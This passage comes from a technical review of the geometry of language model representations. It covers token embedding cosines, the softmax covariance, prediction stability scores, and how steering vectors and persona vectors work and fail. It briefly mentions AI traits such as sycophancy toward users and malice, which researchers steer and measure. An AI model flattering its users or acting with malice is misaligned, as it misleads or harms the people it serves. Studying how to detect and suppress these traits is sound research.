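The overlaps are weaker evidence, because random vectors also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m. In the toy model, the team found that the overlaps usually varied less than those of random vectors, which suggests that training had arranged the vectors. They did not make this comparison for the language models, where the overlaps were too noisy to fit a line to.

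The derivation also applies only partly to language models. To connect overlaps to a language model's loss, the team assumes that the final hidden vector for a token points exactly along that token's unembedding row. This assumption restores the toy model's link between writing and reading, but a real transformer computes its hidden vector through many layers and needn't satisfy the assumption. The raw overlaps also can't determine the loss, because the softmax cancels any component that all the rows share. In the small models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, the mean squared cosines were at least 0.44, far above 1/m, probably mostly because of a shared component.

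The toy experiments show that overlaps can produce a scaling law, and the language model results are consistent with this happening in practice. A stronger test would be to train language models of the same width and depth but with different overlaps, after subtracting the average row.

### Token embeddings and their random starting point

The embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, shows more clearly how much near-orthogonality exists before training. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in 45 open models. In many of them, the distribution was centred near zero and closely resembled that of a randomly initialised matrix. Training had shifted it slightly towards higher values and added a longer tail of similar pairs, such as "cat" and "cats".

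Guha summarises each model by a threshold, the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, meant to separate accidental from meaningful similarity. The threshold was below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14, most of which use weight tying.

For random vectors with d coordinates, the same threshold would be about 2/√d, which gives a baseline for the published values:

| Model | Coordinates | Measured threshold | Random vectors |
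|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |

Guha observes that wider models among the 31 tend to have lower thresholds, and suggests that embeddings may be closer to orthogonal in larger models. But the threshold for random vectors falls faster with width. The measured threshold is 1.4 times the random one for TinyLlama and 3.1 times for the largest Llama, so the embeddings of wider models tend to be less orthogonal relative to chance.

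The paper also argues that training packs vectors far more efficiently than chance, but special packing isn't needed to explain the low cosine threshold it measures. For Llama 2 7B, that threshold is 0.0645, at which a standard formula for random vectors allows only about 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. The formula limits the largest cosine among all pairs, whereas many pairs exceed the measured threshold. 32,000 random vectors with the same number of coordinates would have a threshold of 0.031, and only their most similar pair would reach about 0.09.

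Near-orthogonal token embeddings are compatible with superposition, but they would also occur if training had left most of the random starting values in place. They are even weaker evidence about the features inside the network. Guha calls the step from embeddings to features a hypothesis, and finds that in several untied models a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely orthogonal.

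### Covariance at the output of a language model

A covariance matrix appears in the output of every model that ends in a softmax, with no assumption about features. If h is the final hidden vector and wᵢ is the unembedding row for token i, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h − A(h)), where A(h) = log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

A, called the log normaliser, corresponds to ψ in the word2vec derivation. Its first derivative with respect to h is the average row, weighted by probability:

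∇A = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ = w̄

A small change δ in the hidden vector changes pᵢ by approximately pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄) · δ. Differentiating the average row therefore gives

∇²A = Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ = H

H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, with each token weighted by the probability the model assigns it. The Σ in the causal inner product instead weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it is the same in every context.

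Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use A to write the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions exactly. For small changes, H then determines it:

KL = A(h + δ) − A(h) − w̄ · δ ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

If δ has length r and a random direction in d dimensions, the average KL divergence is about r²/(2d) times the trace of H. The trace therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to small random changes in h. The trace equals Σᵢ pᵢ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖², so adding the same vector to every wᵢ doesn't change it.

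Take three tokens with the rows (2,0), (0,2) and (0,0). The trace can be computed for two hidden vectors, one giving an uncertain prediction and the other a confident one:

| Hidden vector | Probabilities | Average row | Trace of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | (1, 0.5) | 1.75 |
| (2.29, 0) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | (1.96, 0.02) | 0.12 |

In the first case, the squared distances from the average row are 1.25, 3.25 and 1.25, and weighting them by the probabilities gives 1.75. H has a variance of 1 along the first coordinate, so the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.00500 when that coordinate of h increases by 0.1, and the exact value is 0.00499. The unembedding rows are the same in both cases, but the confident prediction is about 15 times less sensitive on average.

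This covariance trace describes how the possible output tokens vary for a single hidden vector. Guiducci and colleagues measured the trace for an agent's embeddings over time, so the derivation does not support their explanation.

### A stability score for predictions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use a closely related quantity to estimate how far the hidden vector can move before the prediction changes by a set amount. Their score is

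ε / √(Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²)

where ε is the largest acceptable change in the list of probabilities, measured as a Euclidean distance. The probabilities are squared because each one changes in proportion to itself. The main text distinguishes this sum from the covariance trace, though an appendix equation wrongly treats them as equal.

The difference matters most when the model is uncertain. If the average squared distance of the rows from w̄ is fixed, the trace is the same for 10 equally likely tokens as for 1,000, but the stability score is ten times as high for 1,000. This helps explain why, across 309 varied prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the stability score had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens the model was choosing among. In 360 high-confidence cases, that correlation fell to 0.08, and the stability score instead had a correlation of 0.62 with the gap between the top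 two tokens' scores.

A stable prediction isn't necessarily correct. In one arithmetic problem about a tree trimmer, the model answered correctly with a stability score of 8.2. Adding the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week made the answer wrong and raised the score to 47. With a different prompt, the answer was still wrong and the score was 49,450.

Scores this high can't be literal distances. With the team's setting of ε = 1, the confident three-token prediction has a score of 18, but moving its hidden vector by 4.6, to (−2.29, 0), already changes the probabilities by 1.19. The formula assumes small changes, so it works better for comparing predictions than for guaranteeing a safe distance.

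The team also used the score to improve prompts. Prompts chosen for both accuracy and stability had a worst-case accuracy of 65 percent under small changes in wording, compared with 40 percent for prompts chosen by perplexity. Their average accuracies were almost the same, at 72 and 70 percent. This suggests the score is useful in practice, but the two groups of prompts differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stability.

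### The trace still depends on the coordinates

A transformation can change even the trace of H without changing the model's function. In the uncertain three-token example, doubling the first coordinate of every hidden vector and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding row lowers the trace from 1.75 to 1. In a transformer without weight tying, merging the gains of the final normalisation layer into the unembedding matrix can also change the trace.

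The trace changes because using it assumes that h is equally likely to move in every direction, and movements that are equally likely in every direction stop being so when a coordinate is stretched. For a specified change δ, ½ δᵀHδ stays the same, since δ stretches along with h. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested this kind of formula as a predictor of KL divergence, for changes made a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through 11 models. The calculation first uses derivatives to convert each change into its effect on the final hidden vector. Across 99 cases, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no scale factor fitted to the data.

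A summary number can also avoid the ambiguity if it accounts for how h varies. Let S be the covariance matrix of the small changes in h that occur when, for example, someone rewords a prompt. If those changes average to zero, the expected KL divergence is half the trace of HS. In the three-token example, suppose both coordinates of h vary independently with a variance of 0.01. The expected divergence is then ½ × (1 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.01) = 0.00875. After the stretch, the first coordinate of h has a variance of 0.04 and the matching entry of H is 0.25, so the expected divergence is still 0.00875.

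## Predicting the effect of steering vectors from cosine similarity

Picozzi's formula predicts how much a model's output changes when someone moves an internal vector. Steering is meant to produce a particular change, such as making the model less likely to flatter its users. Researchers measure a direction, then move the model's internal vectors along it, so the intervention directly tests the geometric claim.

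### How to make a steering vector

Joschka Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues studied contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). (This is not the Braun who worked with Grant and Saxe on linear networks.) The method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they show the target behaviour. Braun's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), gives an example from a dataset on short-sighted choices. Both prompts offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and each ends with the letter of a different answer.

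The model reads the prompt once with each letter, and the researcher saves the vector at that letter from a middle layer. Subtracting one vector from the other gives a difference Δᵢ for question i. The steering vector is the average difference:

s = (1/N) · Σᵢ Δᵢ

To steer the model, the researcher adds λs to the vector at the same layer each time the model produces a token, where λ sets the strength of the steering.

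Braun and colleagues made such vectors for 36 two-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs for each. They then steered the model with λ = 1 on 500 new questions per dataset and measured the change in the matching answer's score relative to the other answer's. This relative score rose on average but fell on about a third of the questions. The share of questions on which it fell ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

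### Differences that agree and differences that cancel

To find out why some behaviours are easier to steer, the team calculated the cosine between each difference and the steering vector, and averaged these cosines over the dataset. This is the dataset's agreement. Two differences of length 5 are enough to see how it works:

| Differences | Average | Length of average | Mean cosine with average |
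|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) and (4, −3) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.80 |
| (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8) | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| (3, 4) and (−3, −4) | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |

The more the differences vary in direction, the more they cancel and the shorter their average s becomes. The last two columns give the same information. The average inner product of the differences with s is ‖s‖², so if every difference has length r, the mean cosine is ‖s‖/r.

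In the real data, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. For these ratios, the formula gives an agreement of about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and below 0.25 in the hardest. Even if the differences were all orthogonal, agreement would be slightly above zero, because each difference is part of the average. With 250 orthogonal differences of equal length, it would be 1/√250, or about 0.06.

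### How well agreement and separation predict success

Higher agreement went with larger steering effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. So were those for a second measure, which is how well the two kinds of prompt separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((v⁺ + v⁻)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the two groups' average positions along that direction, and v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances. If the averages are at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives d′ = 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1 and a lot of overlap. Steering moves every vector by the same amount, so it plausibly works better when the groups are compact and far apart.

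The correlation with effect size may have a simpler cause. The team used the same multiplier for every dataset, so datasets with high agreement got longer added vectors relative to their differences. Even if every direction were equally effective per unit of length, the longer vectors would tend to have larger effects. Rescaling all the steering vectors to the same length would remove this problem. The correlation with the share of questions moving the wrong way is better evidence, because when the added vector is small, its length affects how far an answer's score moves but not whether it rises or falls.

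In most datasets, a steering vector made from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from all 500 available pairs. The vectors were stable even where they steered badly, so too little data doesn't explain the failures. This supports Braun's view that some behaviours have no single direction that suits every question.

Braun also trained linear classifiers to find other directions that separate the two groups, and these directions separated the groups even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because the classifiers had 1,000 vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. A linear classifier can almost always separate so few points perfectly in that many dimensions, even with random labels.

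### A ratio that includes the covariance trace

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the test on six models and 38 datasets, at many layers. Besides agreement, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (T⁺ + T⁻)

T⁺ and T⁻ are the covariance traces of the two groups of vectors. Dividing by them gives a ratio that, unlike the trace, doesn't depend on scale. If s has length 4 and both traces are 20, the ratio is 16/40 = 0.4. Doubling every vector gives 64/160, which is also 0.4. Rotating the vectors doesn't change the ratio either, so it suits the vectors between a transformer's blocks, where rotation and overall scale are the main arbitrary choices.

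They measured success as the rise in the preferred answer's relative score per unit of λ. Across combinations of dataset and layer, its correlation with each measure fell in these ranges for the six models:

| Measure | Correlation with steering success |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Agreement (mean cosine) | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 |

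With all models pooled and differences between datasets removed, the correlation was still 0.74 for the ratio and 0.65 for agreement. These results are strong for such simple statistics and extend the earlier finding well beyond one model. But the numerator of the ratio is the squared length of the steering vector, so if λ multiplies the raw average, as in Braun's experiments, vector length could again explain part of the correlation.

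Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that both measures work because they show how closely the steering vector matches the behaviour's true direction. To test this, they built artificial vectors from one target direction and many distracting ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the steering vector and the target, and almost no correlation with how much the directions overlapped. This supports their explanation where a true direction exists, but it doesn't test Braun's alternative, because every artificial dataset was built with a single true direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results on language models as correlational and say that a third factor could cause both separation and steering success.

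### Persona vectors and fine-tuning

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to character traits such as malice and sycophancy, and called the directions persona vectors. Their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model answers questions under instructions either to show the trait or to suppress it. A second model scores the answers, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the passing answers in each set.

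According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. Adding a persona vector brings out the trait, and subtracting the vector suppresses it. *Where is the Mind?* also gives a reason to expect this. If fine-tuning adds a constant vector b to the activations, and b is a multiple of the persona vector, then fine-tuning and steering are the same operation.

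Fine-tuning also shifts a model's activations in ways that aren't specific to the trait being trained. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait, and measured how each copy's average activation shifted on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84. A drift common to all the copies made up about 0.52 of the length of each shift. Two shifts that shared only this drift would have a cosine of about 0.52², or 0.27, which is a fairer baseline than zero.

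After the team removed the common drift, traits with opposite behaviours had directions no more opposed than those of random pairs (p = 0.68). These were different traits, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, rather than one trait trained in both directions. The shifts also came from fine-tuning rather than contrasting instructions, so the result doesn't contradict the persona vector study. But it means movement along a persona vector could partly be drift that any fine-tuning would cause.

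Hunter and colleagues found drift in behaviour too. In a larger experiment with newer models, they measured how training for one trait changed the others. The average side effect of the other training runs predicted these changes with a rank correlation of 0.58, although it took no account of which trait was being trained. Predictions from cosine similarity should have to beat this kind of baseline. Training on neutral data, another useful control, also shifted the models' traits.

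Persona vectors can steer a model even when their cosine similarity with the final vectors is low. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from saved checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The earliest usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining and had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones. They still steered the finished chat model, though later vectors generally worked better. The team scaled each steering vector to a fixed fraction of the steered model's typical activation length, so these comparisons avoid the length problem in Braun's study.

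The effects also varied a lot between answers. In one test on the base model, steering towards malice raised the judge's score by an average of 11.2 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26.5.

### Geometric movement and causal effect in 23 models

Fine-tuning can change a behaviour without moving the directions that support it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, separate the possibilities with a simple model. For each behaviour they select a few dozen internal units that help predict it and find the main directions in which those units vary. If z is the model's position along these directions, the log odds of the behaviour are approximately

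β · (z + τ)

where β is the strength of the effect on the output and τ sets a threshold. With one direction, z = 2, β = 1 and τ = −1, the log odds are 1. Moving z to 3 raises them to 2, and so does doubling β. The output changes by the same amount in both cases, and the direction itself stays where it was.

Wang and colleagues applied this to repetition and sycophancy in 23 models. For each model, they estimated how well the directions separate outputs with and without the behaviour, and the "causal gain", which is how much the log odds change per unit of intervention. If separation were a good guide to causal effect, the two should rise together. Recalculating from the published table gives a correlation of 0.12 for repetition and −0.30 for sycophancy, neither statistically significant. For sycophancy, the 9-billion-parameter chat model of Gemma 2 has a separation of 9.05 and a gain of 0.01,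 while the 4-billion-parameter chat model of Gemma 3 has a similar separation of 8.42 but a gain of 0.47.

This suggests that separation is a poor way to compare the same behaviour across models, perhaps because a unit of intervention means something different in each. It doesn't refute the earlier correlations, which compared many behaviours within one model.

The team also tracked the directions during training, in Llama-3.1-8B only. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The overlap between the original and new directions, measured as an average squared cosine, was 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.94 after DPO. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while DPO mainly changes how the model uses it.

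The difference in movement held for both behaviours, whether training increased or reduced them. The second half of the conclusion is less certain because the estimates of position and gain varied with condition and method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the overlaps alone don't prove what caused the remaining change in behaviour.

### Many directions can steer the same behaviour

A steering vector can work reliably without pointing along the direction the model normally uses. For a small push s, the change in an answer's score is approximately g · s, where g lists how sensitive the score is to each coordinate. If g = (1, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) both raise the score by 1, although their cosine is only 0.2. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many very different vectors have the same effect.

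Braun and colleagues made steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, for example with added instructions or worked examples. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt clearly worked best. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding orthogonal changes to a steering vector can leave its effect on behaviour unchanged. It concludes that successful steering doesn't show that a particular direction represents a concept.

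Researchers also can't tell from the angle between two steering vectors alone whether they can control the two traits separately. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one direction in a language model can affect another, even when the two are orthogonal. Overlapping directions can still give fairly selective control. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine similarity of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness changed carelessness less than it changed nervousness.

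*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all the trait directions orthogonal substantially weakened steering, possibly because it pushed the vectors away from the activations the model normally produces. Its method therefore separates only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.
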